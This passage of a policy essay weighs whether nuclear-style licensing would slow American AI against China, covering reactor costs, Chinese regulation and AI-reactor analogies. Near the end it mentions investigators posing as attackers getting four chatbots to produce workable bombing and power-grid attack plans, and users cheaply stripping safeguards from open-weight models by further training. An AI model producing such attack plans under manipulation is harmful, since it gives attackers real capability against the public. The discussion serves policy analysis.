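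Cohen described two ways that rules raised costs. Regulators tightened requirements and never loosened them, so a plant built in the late 1970s needed 41% more steel, 27% more concrete, 50% more piping and 36% more electrical cable than one of the same output built in the early 1970s. They also changed requirements during construction, which did more damage. A supervisor who found a pipe in the way of a valve would once have moved it a few inches, but now he had to ask the engineers at head office, who reran their calculations for vibration and earthquakes while the pipefitters waited.

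Cohen concluded that tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. He found that the real cost of labour and materials had doubled, and that longer construction had doubled the total again. But most of the second doubling is inflation, which he meant to exclude. In one of OTA's worked cases, with inflation at 7% and interest at 12%, stretching construction from 8 years to 12 raises the cost by about half in nominal terms but by only 14% in constant dollars. Replacing the second doubling with OTA's figure reduces Cohen's fourfold increase to 2 × 1.14, or about 2.3. The right number is a little higher, because his example adds five years of construction rather than four.

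Cohen also attributed nearly all of the first doubling to the rules, although his own data suggest that management mattered too. In 1987 labour cost $1,520 a kilowatt at a typical plant and $660 at the best ones, which bought the same materials and were regulated by the same NRC. Cohen's explanation was that some managers kept in close contact with the agency and anticipated its decisions, while others waited for them to be announced. That is plausible, but it would make the managers who waited responsible for part of the cost.

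The effect of regulation is easier to isolate when one company built nearly the same plant twice. Florida Power & Light finished St. Lucie 1 in 1976 and St. Lucie 2 in 1983, and the second cost about 50% more in constant dollars. Commonwealth Edison expected Byron, then unfinished, to cost about 90% more than Zion, which it had finished a decade before. According to OTA, the companies intended each pair to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management. Two pairs are a small sample, and the Byron figure is an estimate, but they suggest that rules raised costs by half or more even for experienced builders.

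Eash-Gates and colleagues tracked 61 categories of cost for one standard Westinghouse design from 1976 to 1987. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase in construction costs. In 1988, the people who compiled the underlying database attributed the increase to new safety rules, the builders' reaction to them, rework, inflexible quality checks and the low morale that resulted from all of these.

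To get at the causes more precisely, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around a reactor. The direct cost of each material, per watt of the plant's capacity, is

(V / Q) × (f × p + w / v)

where V is the volume of the structure, Q the plant's capacity, f the fraction of the structure made of that material, p the material's price, w the hourly wage and v the volume that a worker installs in an hour. If v halves, labour costs double. Between 1976 and 1987 v fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. Using patents, journal papers and a survey of workers, the researchers then judged what lay behind each change. They attributed about 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on the site.

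That 30% does little to explain why building stopped. It covers only the direct cost of one structure, which made up 3 or 4% of the cost of a whole plant in 1976 and 1987. The last reactor was ordered long before 1987, but about four-fifths of the increase came after that year, when Westinghouse adopted a design with a much thicker steel shell. The figure also counts safety costs narrowly. It excludes the new design, which the researchers classed as research and development although safety was one of its aims, and losses from poor morale and bad scheduling, to which rules may have contributed.

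*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models the gap between a well-run plant of 1987, which took 72 months to build, and a typical one, which took 98 months and cost $1.31 billion more. It assigns 41% of the extra cost to design and management, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. Both plants faced the rules of 1987, so the comparison leaves out whatever those rules added to the cost of the well-run plant. The regulator's share also depends on the model's assumptions about the builders' competence.

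Even perfect data would not give a single figure for regulation's share of the cost increase. Suppose new rules increase the work in a plant by half, and bad management doubles the hours each task takes. The cost rises from 1 to 3. The rules would have added 0.5 under good management, a quarter of that increase, but they added 1 under bad management, or half. The logarithmic method that Eash-Gates and colleagues use to divide such effects would give the rules 37%, and none of these answers is wrong. On real sites the causes also affected one another: a new rule forced a redesign, interest built up while crews waited, and a utility short of cash slowed the work further. Some utilities delayed their plants on purpose because demand was weak, and those months are included in the averages that critics of regulation cite.

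### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant on Long Island was licensed, but the project still failed. According to Cohen, who was hostile to the plant's opponents, they prolonged the hearings on its construction permit by three years, partly by reading newspaper articles aloud and presenting a sham expert with invented degrees. By 1983 the expected cost had reached about $3,500 a kilowatt in 1982 dollars, four times that of Duke Power's McGuire plant.

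The worst delay came after the plant was finished. Following the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each reactor, and Suffolk County refused to take part in the evacuation exercises. The NRC ruled that the police would help in a real accident and granted a full-power licence in April 1989. Two months later the plant shut down for good, after New York State offered to buy it for $1 and dismantle it.

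The federal regulator approved Shoreham, but local and state politicians were able to stop it because a federal rule had made their cooperation a condition of the licence. Massachusetts used the same rule to delay the finished Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for about three years, at a cost of $1 billion, before the NRC let it run. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes a 1983 study that called this risk "The Utility Director's Dilemma": a company could spend $2–3 billion over 12 to 14 years on a plant and then be unable to operate it. A director who feared that outcome had reason to avoid nuclear power even if the average cost looked acceptable.

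### Fourteen licences, two reactors

In 2007 the NRC received its first application for a new reactor in almost three decades, and by early 2009 it had applications for 26. Natural gas had been at record prices, a 2005 law offered loan guarantees and tax credits, and many people expected Congress to limit carbon emissions. The agency later licensed 14 reactors, of which builders started four and finished two.

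The owners of the other ten had permission to build and never began. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer transhumanist_atom_understander, offers two explanations besides regulation. The first is that hydraulic fracturing made natural gas cheap, and gas turbines cost little to build. A commenter on the post cites a 2015 paper estimating that fracturing cut gas prices by more than 45%. The writer gives more weight to the 2008 financial crisis, after which American electricity generation stopped growing. Without a forecast of growing demand, utilities had no business case for any reactor.

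Licensing may still have kept these projects from starting before gas became cheap. The NRC issued the first four licences in early 2012 and the other ten between 2015 and 2018. But a reactor begun in 2009 would have taken most of a decade to build, so its owner would have had to compete with the same cheap gas after already borrowing to build it.

The four reactors that builders did start were all Westinghouse AP1000s, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Vogtle was finished seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, even with heavy support from government loans. McEntush thinks strict regulation is a core reason for the cost of new designs, but also lists several mistakes by the companies. Westinghouse started building before it had finished the design, misjudged how long prefabricated parts would take, and relied on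 inexperienced crews. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that, by the time of their study, workers at the two sites were installing concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and steel three to four times more slowly.

The NRC contributed to the delay by requiring Westinghouse to update its AP1000 reactor design. Vogtle's owners and contractors fought over $800 million in costs from late regulatory approvals. The contractors also billed the owners an extra $58 million for excavation, according to Forsyth and colleagues. The owners paid half and the contractors sued for the rest, all before anyone had poured the first nuclear-grade concrete.

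At V.C. Summer, the engineering firm Bechtel reported in 2015 that the contract was not working well for the owners or the builders. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the owners abandoned the project that summer after spending $9 billion. The NRC had licensed V.C. Summer and Vogtle within two months of each other, for the same design, so the licence does not explain why only Vogtle was completed.

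### How much licensing explains

The evidence only partly supports the first premise, that licensing stopped American reactor building. Rules probably raised the cost of a plant by at least half during the 1970s and early 1980s, and may have doubled it, which helps explain why utilities gave up on reactors sooner than on coal plants. With looser rules, utilities would probably have finished some, perhaps many, of the 124 reactors they cancelled. They would still have slowed their orders from the 1973 pace, because they had more generating capacity than they needed and could not easily borrow to build more.

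Much of the regulatory damage also came from rules that changed during construction, a separate problem from having to obtain a licence. Reactors that received construction permits between 1971 and 1974 took about 120 months to build. Those that received permits from the NRC between 1975 and 1977, whose designers had more time to plan for the new requirements, took about 100. OTA warned that the later group was small and that some of its plants were still unfinished.

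## How China and other countries built reactors under strict rules

China is building about half of the world's new reactors, and no Chinese company may start one without the government's permission. The argument's second premise is that China leads because its regulation is lighter or quicker than America's. If Chinese rules are about as strict, the lead must have other causes.

China had 60 operating reactors and 36 under construction in May 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026). Those figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that keeps the standard register of reactors. The IAEA's tables, *In Operation & Suspended Operation* and *Under Construction*, list 94 operating reactors in the United States and none under construction.

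Press counts of Chinese reactors are often higher. *China Is on Track to Being World's Top Nuclear Energy Producer* (Lin, 2026) gives a total of 112, but that includes 39 under construction and 11 that had only received approval. The number of Chinese reactors listed as under construction in the IAEA's register rose from 29 in January to 36 in May. Builders started only two in that time and finished two others, so most of the increase probably reflects late reporting.

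The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, combines the IAEA's data with other sources. Its *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* gave these figures in October 2026, with output in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours):

| Country | Operable reactors | Under construction | Output in 2025 (TWh) | Share of the country's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 | 0 | 785.6 | 17.7% |
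| China | 65 | 38 | 449.9 | 5.0% |
| France | 57 | 0 | 375.7 | 68.1% |
| South Korea | 26 | 4 | 175.5 | 31.0% |
| Japan | 33 | 2 | 94.7 | 9.4% |

The United States still generates about 75% more nuclear electricity than China, mostly from reactors it finished before 1990. China will probably take the lead once most of the reactors it is building are running. It aims for 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030, which would take roughly 40 more large reactors in five years. China missed its nuclear target in each of the last three five-year plans, according to *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

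### How China licenses reactors

China's cabinet, the State Council, decides which reactor projects may go ahead, and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, part of the environment ministry, reviews their safety. A company needs a permit from the safety regulator before it builds a reactor and a licence before it operates one, and it must submit an environmental assessment at both stages. This sequence resembles Part 50, the older American licensing process.

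In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days China's State Council stopped approving new reactors and ordered safety inspections of all the country's nuclear plants, including those under construction. It lifted the freeze in October 2012 but required new reactors to meet third-generation standards, which demand better protection against a loss of cooling and better containment of a meltdown. It also restricted new reactors to the coast for the time being. Approvals remained rare, and the State Council granted none for commercial plants from 2016 to 2018.

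The NRC licensed four reactors in early 2012, during the Chinese freeze. By that measure, the American regulator was more permissive than the Chinese one.

Approvals have since become regular. By CSIS's count, the State Council has approved at least ten reactors a year since 2022. The World Nuclear Association's *China (mainland)* lists 11 approved in August 2024 and 10 in April 2025. World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026) reports that the State Council approved eight more, of two Chinese designs, on 31 July 2026.

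All eight are in coastal provinces. Companies had prepared inland sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi before Fukushima, but those projects have been on hold ever since. The IAEA's profile of China quotes an official plan to "safely and steadily promote the construction of coastal nuclear power". On siting, China is much stricter than the United States, where the same policy would have ruled out the inland Dresden, Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois.

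China also passed an Atomic Energy Law in September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It is a general law that both promotes nuclear energy and requires that it be kept safe, and it adds to a separate nuclear safety law from 2017. In *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, Nye credits the new law, among other signs of steady policy, with helping China avoid the rising costs of Western projects. The law is too recent to explain any reactor now running, but it may reassure investors in future ones.

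### Laxer or steadier?

Some parts of the Chinese system are easier on builders. *How Innovative Is China in Nuclear Power?* (2024), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists streamlined safety and environmental approvals among the ways the government supports the industry. Opponents have no equivalent of the American contested hearing, and a county could hardly stop a finished plant the way Suffolk County helped stop Shoreham. The state owns the main builders, so the government is usually approving reactors for its own companies.

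Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly Chinese inspectors enforce the rules. The State Council demanded "the world's highest safety standards" when it approved the July 2026 projects, according to *China approves 4 new nuclear power projects* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. That phrase describes an aim, so it doesn't show how strictly the rules are enforced.

China and the United States have both built Westinghouse's AP1000, which allows a better comparison. No one had built one before China began the first, at Sanmen, in 2009, and that reactor took more than nine years. Vogtle 3, the first American AP1000 to run, took a little over ten. Chinese builders usually need five or six years for designs they know, so their speed seems to depend more on familiarity with the reactor than on a lenient regulator. The comparison isn't perfect, because Vogtle's builders could learn from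 Sanmen's mistakes.

The best evidence that Chinese rules are steadier comes from reactors that were under construction when the Fukushima accident happened. Shangwei Liu, a researcher at Harvard, shows in the talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power* that most of the plants in China's first big wave were started before the accident and finished after it, and that their costs stayed relatively low. American plants that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident fared much worse. Beijing put most of the burden of its new standards on reactors whose construction had not begun.

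Those later reactors did cost more at first. At Taishan, where China built a large French design, the cost rose from about 50 billion yuan to 85 billion. So stricter safety standards raised costs in China too, though Liu attributes the extra cost and time to the difficulty of building any design for the first time.

### What made Chinese plants cheap

In the fullest study of Chinese costs, *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (*Nature*, July 2025), Liu, He and colleagues found that overnight construction costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France.

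Nobody publishes audited costs for Chinese reactors. Liu took the final investment in each plant from news reports, industry yearbooks and environmental assessments, removed interest at an assumed rate of 3.5%, and converted the results to 2020 dollars. The estimates for current Chinese plants are $1,800 to $2,500 a kilowatt, compared with about $15,000 for Vogtle. Liu and his colleagues warn that exchange rates and inflation distort comparisons between countries, but the error would have to be enormous to account for a gap of six times or more.

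The July 2026 approvals involve about $24 billion of investment, according to China Economic Review's *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (2026). Spread over roughly 9.4 gigawatts, that is about $2,550 a kilowatt, close to the top of Liu's range, although the final cost could exceed the planned budget.

Liu's main explanation is that Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones. Plants with a larger share of Chinese content cost less, and some components, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much as the imports they replaced. But Chinese content rose in the same years that builders settled on standard designs, so the correlation cannot separate the effects of the two changes. American builders could not have made the same saving, because they already bought from American suppliers in the 1970s, when their costs were rising fastest.

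Repeating the same design helped less than its advocates suggest. ITIF expects China's rapid building to bring large gains from experience, but Liu found little sign of them in construction times. As firms gained experience, they put up the buildings faster but installed the equipment more slowly, and the second reactor in a pair took about as long as the first. One standard model used in southern China did become cheaper, but its builders were also buying more Chinese parts and building as many as six reactors on a site. Continuous building may still help by keeping suppliers in business and crews employed, which these tests would miss.

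Chinese builders also benefit from state finance, which overnight costs don't reflect because they exclude interest. State banks lend about 70% of the cost of a Chinese reactor at rates as low as 1.4%, according to ITIF. If a builder spends evenly over n years and pays interest at rate r, interest increases the cost by a fraction of roughly (1 + r)^(n/2) − 1. At Liu's 3.5%, interest adds 11% to the cost of a six-year project. At 8%, it adds 26% to the same project and 53% to one that takes eleven years. In this example, shortening the project from eleven years to six saves more than lowering the rate from 8% to 3.5%.

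The companies can also count on selling the power. Electricity demand has grown for decades, and the government sets stable prices. It also refunds much of the value-added tax for a plant's first 15 years. ITIF valued the refund for CGN, one of the two largest operators, at about $532 million in 2022, nearly 40% of the company's net profit. American utilities lost this kind of certainty about sales when demand growth slowed in 1973.

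Rules can explain only part of the cost gap. The upper estimate is that regulation doubled the cost of American plants in the 1970s and early 1980s. If it also doubled the cost of Vogtle, the plant would still have cost about $7,500 a kilowatt without it, three times as much as an expensive Chinese plant. Cheaper labour, domestic suppliers and experienced crews would have to account for the rest.

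Chinese builders lose these advantages abroad. Liu says the Chinese reactor that costs about $2,000 a kilowatt in China costs twice that in Pakistan.

### Ten to fifteen years ahead

The widely repeated claim that China is 10 to 15 years ahead of the United States in nuclear power comes from ITIF's study. It is mainly about the ability to put fourth-generation reactors into service, most of which cool the core with something other than ordinary water, such as helium or molten salt. China began running the first commercial one, the gas-cooled Shidaowan plant, in December 2023.

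ITIF assessed Chinese innovation by studying two Chinese companies in detail, interviewing specialists, holding a roundtable, and counting patents and scientific papers. None of these methods produces a number of years, so the figure of 10 to 15 years is a judgement. The paper and patent counts give a less one-sided picture. In 2022 China had 339 papers in the most-cited 10% in nuclear science and engineering, while the United States had 399. China's share of international nuclear patents rose from 1.3% in 2008 to 13.4% in 2023.

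China's lead is in deployment, and it is much larger for familiar reactors than for new ones. ITIF does not think that China's companies are exceptionally inventive. A participant in its roundtable said that the technology at the Shidaowan plant had been known for decades and that China had simply gone ahead and built it. Building the plant still took 11 years. Linglong One, a small reactor that China meant to open at the end of 2025, was still being tested in January 2026, and CSIS found no announced plan for a second.

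The industry analyst Kenneth Luongo told ITIF that the Chinese "don't have any secret sauce other than state financing", state-backed suppliers and a commitment to build. His list did not include light regulation.

### France, South Korea and Japan

France built most of its reactors with a single state utility and a centralised regulator, but its costs still rose. Liu found that costs stayed stable while builders repeated one design and jumped when they moved to the next, which was usually larger and more complicated. Part of the reason was that French engineers wanted to make an American design more French.

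Economists dispute how steeply France's reactor construction costs rose. Arnulf Grubler, using indirect estimates, argued in 2010 that France had become worse at building reactors as it gained experience. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque later used figures from the national audit office and found a smaller increase, with some learning when builders stuck to one design. The chart in *Nature* used too low a figure for the newest French reactor, Flamanville 3. It showed about $4,000 a kilowatt, the bottom of the published range, but Liu and colleagues have since noted that the French auditors put the cost above $10,000.

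France stopped ordering reactors partly because of costs and partly because it had built more than it needed. As transhumanist_atom_understander points out, this surplus meant that French reactors ran at just 61% of full capacity in 1988. Orders stopped even though the government was friendly to the industry and the regulator was predictable.

South Korea is the usual example of a democracy where reactors became cheaper. Liu, who does not read Korean, says he cannot validate the utility's cost figures. Korean construction times are easier to verify, and they have stayed short. The country's written rules were strict, but in 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts. The authorities had to shut several reactors while workers replaced the parts. Some of Korea's cost advantage may have come from skipping safety checks.

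Japan is the best foreign example for those who fear regulators. After the Fukushima accident, it created a new regulator, which applied tougher standards to existing reactors. In January 2026, nearly 15 years after the accident, the IAEA listed 14 Japanese reactors as operating and 19 as suspended. Courts and local governments caused some of the delay, and the new standards were a response to a real disaster.

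### What so few countries can show

We can't tell from a handful of countries how much each cause contributed. China differs from the United States in its rules, wages, banks, suppliers, demand and ownership of the industry, and with more explanations than countries, many combinations fit the record equally well. But China's example is enough to show that a country can require prior approval and still lead. China requires permission before construction and again before operation, once froze approvals for more than a year, and keeps reactors out of most of its territory, yet it builds more of them than any other country.

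The second premise is mostly wrong. Chinese rules are not clearly lighter, and suppliers, finance and demand explain more of the country's success than quick approvals do. A weaker version is defensible, which is that China benefits from rules that rarely change once a plant is under construction.

Opponents of licensing can make a good argument from that weaker version. They can say that China's regulator is predictable because the government wants the reactors and owns the builders. France and South Korea also built most of their fleets before they had independent nuclear regulators. In a sense, the United States did too, since utilities placed nearly all their orders before Congress separated regulation from promotion. An American AI regulator would face lawsuits, elections and hostile state governments, so it could not promise companies the predictability that Beijing offers its own.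 On this view, the United States can only choose between no licensing and American licensing, which has a record of changing its terms partway through.

The United Arab Emirates is a partial counterexample. It set up a separate nuclear regulator in 2009, hired a Korean consortium to build four reactors of a design already licensed in South Korea, and now gets 22% of its electricity from them. But a state company owns the plant there too, and the regulator had no others to license.

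## Where reactors and AI models are alike and where they differ

The argument's third premise is that rules like those for reactors would slow AI much as they slowed reactors. This premise compares AI with nuclear power stations, but much of the writing on AI and nuclear technology compares AI with nuclear weapons, and speakers often shift from one comparison to the other.

### The power station and the bomb

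Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that people have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) mention Altman's idea of an NRC for AI in the same sentence as a UN proposal for an AI version of the IAEA. But the NRC licenses American nuclear power stations, while the IAEA is best known for checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to bombs.

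In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares today's models to cars, airplanes and drugs when discussing regulation. He acknowledges that the most powerful systems may one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which could call for stricter rules. In discussing geopolitics, he already compares AI to nuclear weapons.

People who argue that regulation would cede leadership to China compare AI to a power station when they predict what licensing would do, and to something closer to a bomb when they say that coming second would be worse than the harms the rules prevent. These comparisons are hard to reconcile. The United States has never let private companies decide for themselves whether to build nuclear weapons, and a 1946 law gave the government a monopoly on the material needed to make them. Anyone who expects AI to settle the balance of power as the bomb did therefore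 has a reason to want more state control over its developers. One way to resolve the conflict is a state AI project, which a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024.

Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly attack the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes three objections. AI has far more uses than nuclear fission, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Nobody can lock up the ingredients of AI as governments lock up plutonium and enriched uranium. And the military value of AI rises gradually with its quality, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Chatham House, 2023), Afina and Lewis add that inspectors can detect tiny traces of bomb materials, while AI is essentially software.

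These are good objections to an IAEA for AI, but they have little bearing on Andreessen's claim about reactors. AI's many uses even support his claim, since a delay does more harm when more people are waiting for the product. AI's gradual military value weakens another part of his side's case, because it makes a lead of a few months worth much less than a monopoly on the bomb.

Klyman and Piliero also say that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, and that AI has none. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, answers that governments negotiated that line and that most proliferation crises were disputes over where it lay. The practical problem for a licensing agency is that a general-purpose model has many uses and a reviewer has to choose which to examine, whereas a power reactor does one job. Amodei would limit the review to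 four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

Chinese state media have adopted the distinction too. A July 2026 Global Times editorial, *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), discussed a New York Times commentary which argued that Washington sees advanced AI as a weapon to guard, while Beijing sees it as a form of energy to share and sell. The editorial uses this to criticise American export controls. But it also says that humanity made nuclear energy usable through international standards, cooperation and safety regulation. That does not support leaving AI unregulated, especially since China requires state permission at every step of nuclear energy.

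Academic research on the analogy offers little help with the third premise. Hatz describes the works on domestic safety rules as quite optimistic. They focus on how nuclear practice could make AI safer, and she reports none on the burden the rules placed on the nuclear industry. The history of reactors can still serve as a warning, but only if whatever damaged the nuclear industry is also present in AI.

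### Money and demand

Delay hurt reactor builders largely through interest. A utility with a half-built plant had spent billions of dollars on a structure with no other use, and even a finished plant such as Seabrook earned nothing while it waited for a licence. An AI developer has most of its capital in chips and data centres. While a regulator examines a new model, the developer can use the same chips to serve customers with the old one or, if the law allows, to train the next. It still loses sales while it waits, but much less of its capital sits idle.

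A leading AI company also looks better able to afford an application than a reactor developer. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing one before it had sold a reactor. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The company released eight flagship models between January and 22 September, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If each had needed a $500 million application, the total would have been $4 billion, or about 6% of a year's revenue at that rate. That would be painful but survivable, though AI companies spend heavily on computing, so revenue overstates what they can afford.

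A start-up could not pay such a bill. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would exempt most of these smaller developers until they tried to compete at the frontier.

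The biggest difference is in demand. American utilities stopped ordering reactors when growth in electricity use slowed and they had too much capacity. AI companies have the opposite problem. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues note that this was twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

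AI companies can also raise capital more easily. Utilities struggled to finance reactors, whereas *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors may change their minds, but for now AI faces neither weak demand nor scarce finance, the two conditions that did most to end reactor orders. This counts heavily against the third premise.

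### How long a model lasts

A review as long as a reactor's could outlast an AI model's time in the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capability for about a year. After it lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic and OpenAI together released a flagship model every 19 days on average in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, they would release about 29 more during a review that took 18 months, the limit Trump set for reactors.

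Customers switch models almost as quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports data from the cloud company Vercel that put the half-life of a model's use at six weeks. If use kept halving at that rate, a model would have about one eight-thousandth of its original traffic after eighteen months, or 13 half-lives. A reactor, by contrast, can run for decades once licensed, so its owner has a long time to earn back the cost of the delay.

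The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Customers who drop a model after six weeks do so because something better has arrived, not because the model has worn out. If every American developer had to wait for approval, each model would stay useful for longer, as GPT-4 did when it had few rivals. Vercel's customers are also mostly software developers, who can often switch models by changing a line of code. The harm to an American company would come from competitors who did not have to wait.

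Reactor designs can also go out of date during a review, as NuScale's first one did. NuScale's second review went much faster, probably because the regulator's staff already knew the design. An AI regulator could likewise focus on what had changed since the previous model. That works less well for AI, because more computing power or a new training method can give a model abilities that its developers did not expect.

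### Copies and substitutes

Licensing is in one respect a lighter burden on AI than on reactors. Each reactor needs its own site, crew and inspections, and under the older licensing route each went through its own review. A developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing, so one approval would cover every copy and cost very little per user.

But because AI models are easy to copy, customers can also switch to foreign ones. When American utilities cancelled reactors, Americans bought their electricity from American coal and gas plants, so China gained no customers. A company waiting for a new American model can download a Chinese one the same day. Cloutier and colleagues judge that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

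Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If open developers kept their pace, a 60-day review would use up half of that lead and a four-month review all of it. Customers could still buy the previous American model during the review, so they would lose only the improvement from one generation to the next. That is a smaller loss than having no reactor at all, but it would grow as the free models caught up. Strong demand would then make matters worse, because customers in a hurry have more reason to go elsewhere. Falling prices would also shrink the revenue that is supposed to pay for compliance, which Cloutier and colleagues say investors already fear.

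Congress could require licences for foreign models too, just as imported drugs need American approval. This would stop companies in the United States from openly selling access to an unapproved Chinese model. It would not stop private downloads or help American companies sell their models in other countries.

Rivals can also catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* connects fears of distillation with the speed at which competitors now match new releases. Its main example is poor evidence for those fears, because the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, far too soon to have trained it on Opus 4.6's answers. The article says that nobody has suggested it did. Where distillation does occur, a licensing requirement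 that delays an American model also delays the outputs its imitators need, so it would slow the followers too, though by less than the leader.

### Buildings, uranium and chips

The largest AI data centres are becoming almost as hard for a government to overlook as a nuclear reactor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and describes a future training centre that would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. It argues that the cost, scarcity and physical size of frontier training make the comparison with nuclear energy more appealing. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, answer critics who call AI intangible by pointing out that all computing happens in physical places, which need guarding much as nuclear plants do.

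A narrow licence is practical because an agency could watch a few companies with enormous data centres and leave the rest of the industry alone. That weakens the fear that licensing would hold back AI in general. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, so an inspector needs the company's records to tell which. American regulators can demand those records from American companies but not from Chinese ones, so the rule would be much easier to enforce in the United States.

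The popular comparison between chips and uranium fits nuclear weapons better than nuclear power. Uranium supply never held back American power stations or stopped China from building its own. A shortage of advanced chips does hold back Chinese AI, to the extent that export controls work. This slightly weakens the third premise, because China could respond to an American pause in reactor building by using more steel and concrete, but it can't yet respond to a pause in AI by adding more advanced chips. AI Frontiers doubts that this will last, given large-scale smuggling and the incentive for Chinese firms to make their own chips.

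### Accidents

Much of the damage to American reactor projects came from rule changes during construction, which regulators made partly because they were still learning how plants fail. An AI regulator would start with less knowledge. Kornbluh quotes a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Amodei writes that in a fixed list of requirements, those that matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says his company has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary rules. An AI regulator would therefore probably have to revise its rules often, which supports the case against licensing.

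On the other hand, revising software is cheaper than moving a reactor's pipes. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can add a filter or withdraw the model within a day. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training. Late changes to the rules would therefore cost a closed developer far less than they cost a utility, while an open developer might be unable to comply.

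Steady rules helped China's reactor builders, but rules that never change are also dangerous. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI in its potential for catastrophe, and cites Japan before the Fukushima accident as a warning. Research cited in the paper found that Japanese officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. An AI agency that promised never to change its requirements could not use what it learned to improve them.

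The evidence that AI is dangerous has grown since 2023, when Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from it. According to Kornbluh, the Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that investigators posing as attackers had got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. This is evidence that chatbots could be misused on a large scale, but it does not establish a risk to human survival, the claim Afina and Lewis mainly doubted.

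Harm from AI would also be harder to contain than harm from a reactor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) compares AI with toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, and leaves test reactors and aircraft out of its main comparison because their threats are usually more localised. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, uses nuclear winter as its preferred comparison. This is the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war and would reach countries that no bomb had hit. If AI is like that, an American licence is less valuable because it cannot protect Americans from a dangerous Chinese model. But a failure by an American developer would also be more serious, which adds to the value of a licence that helps prevent one.

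An accident at one company can damage a whole industry. Three Mile Island changed the rules for every American plant, and Fukushima halted approvals of new reactors in China and shut down most of Japan's reactors for years. A disaster caused by one American AI model could likewise bring hasty restrictions on all of them. By preventing such a disaster, early licensing might protect the American lead, but nobody can yet say how likely that is.

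### If aircraft or drugs were the model

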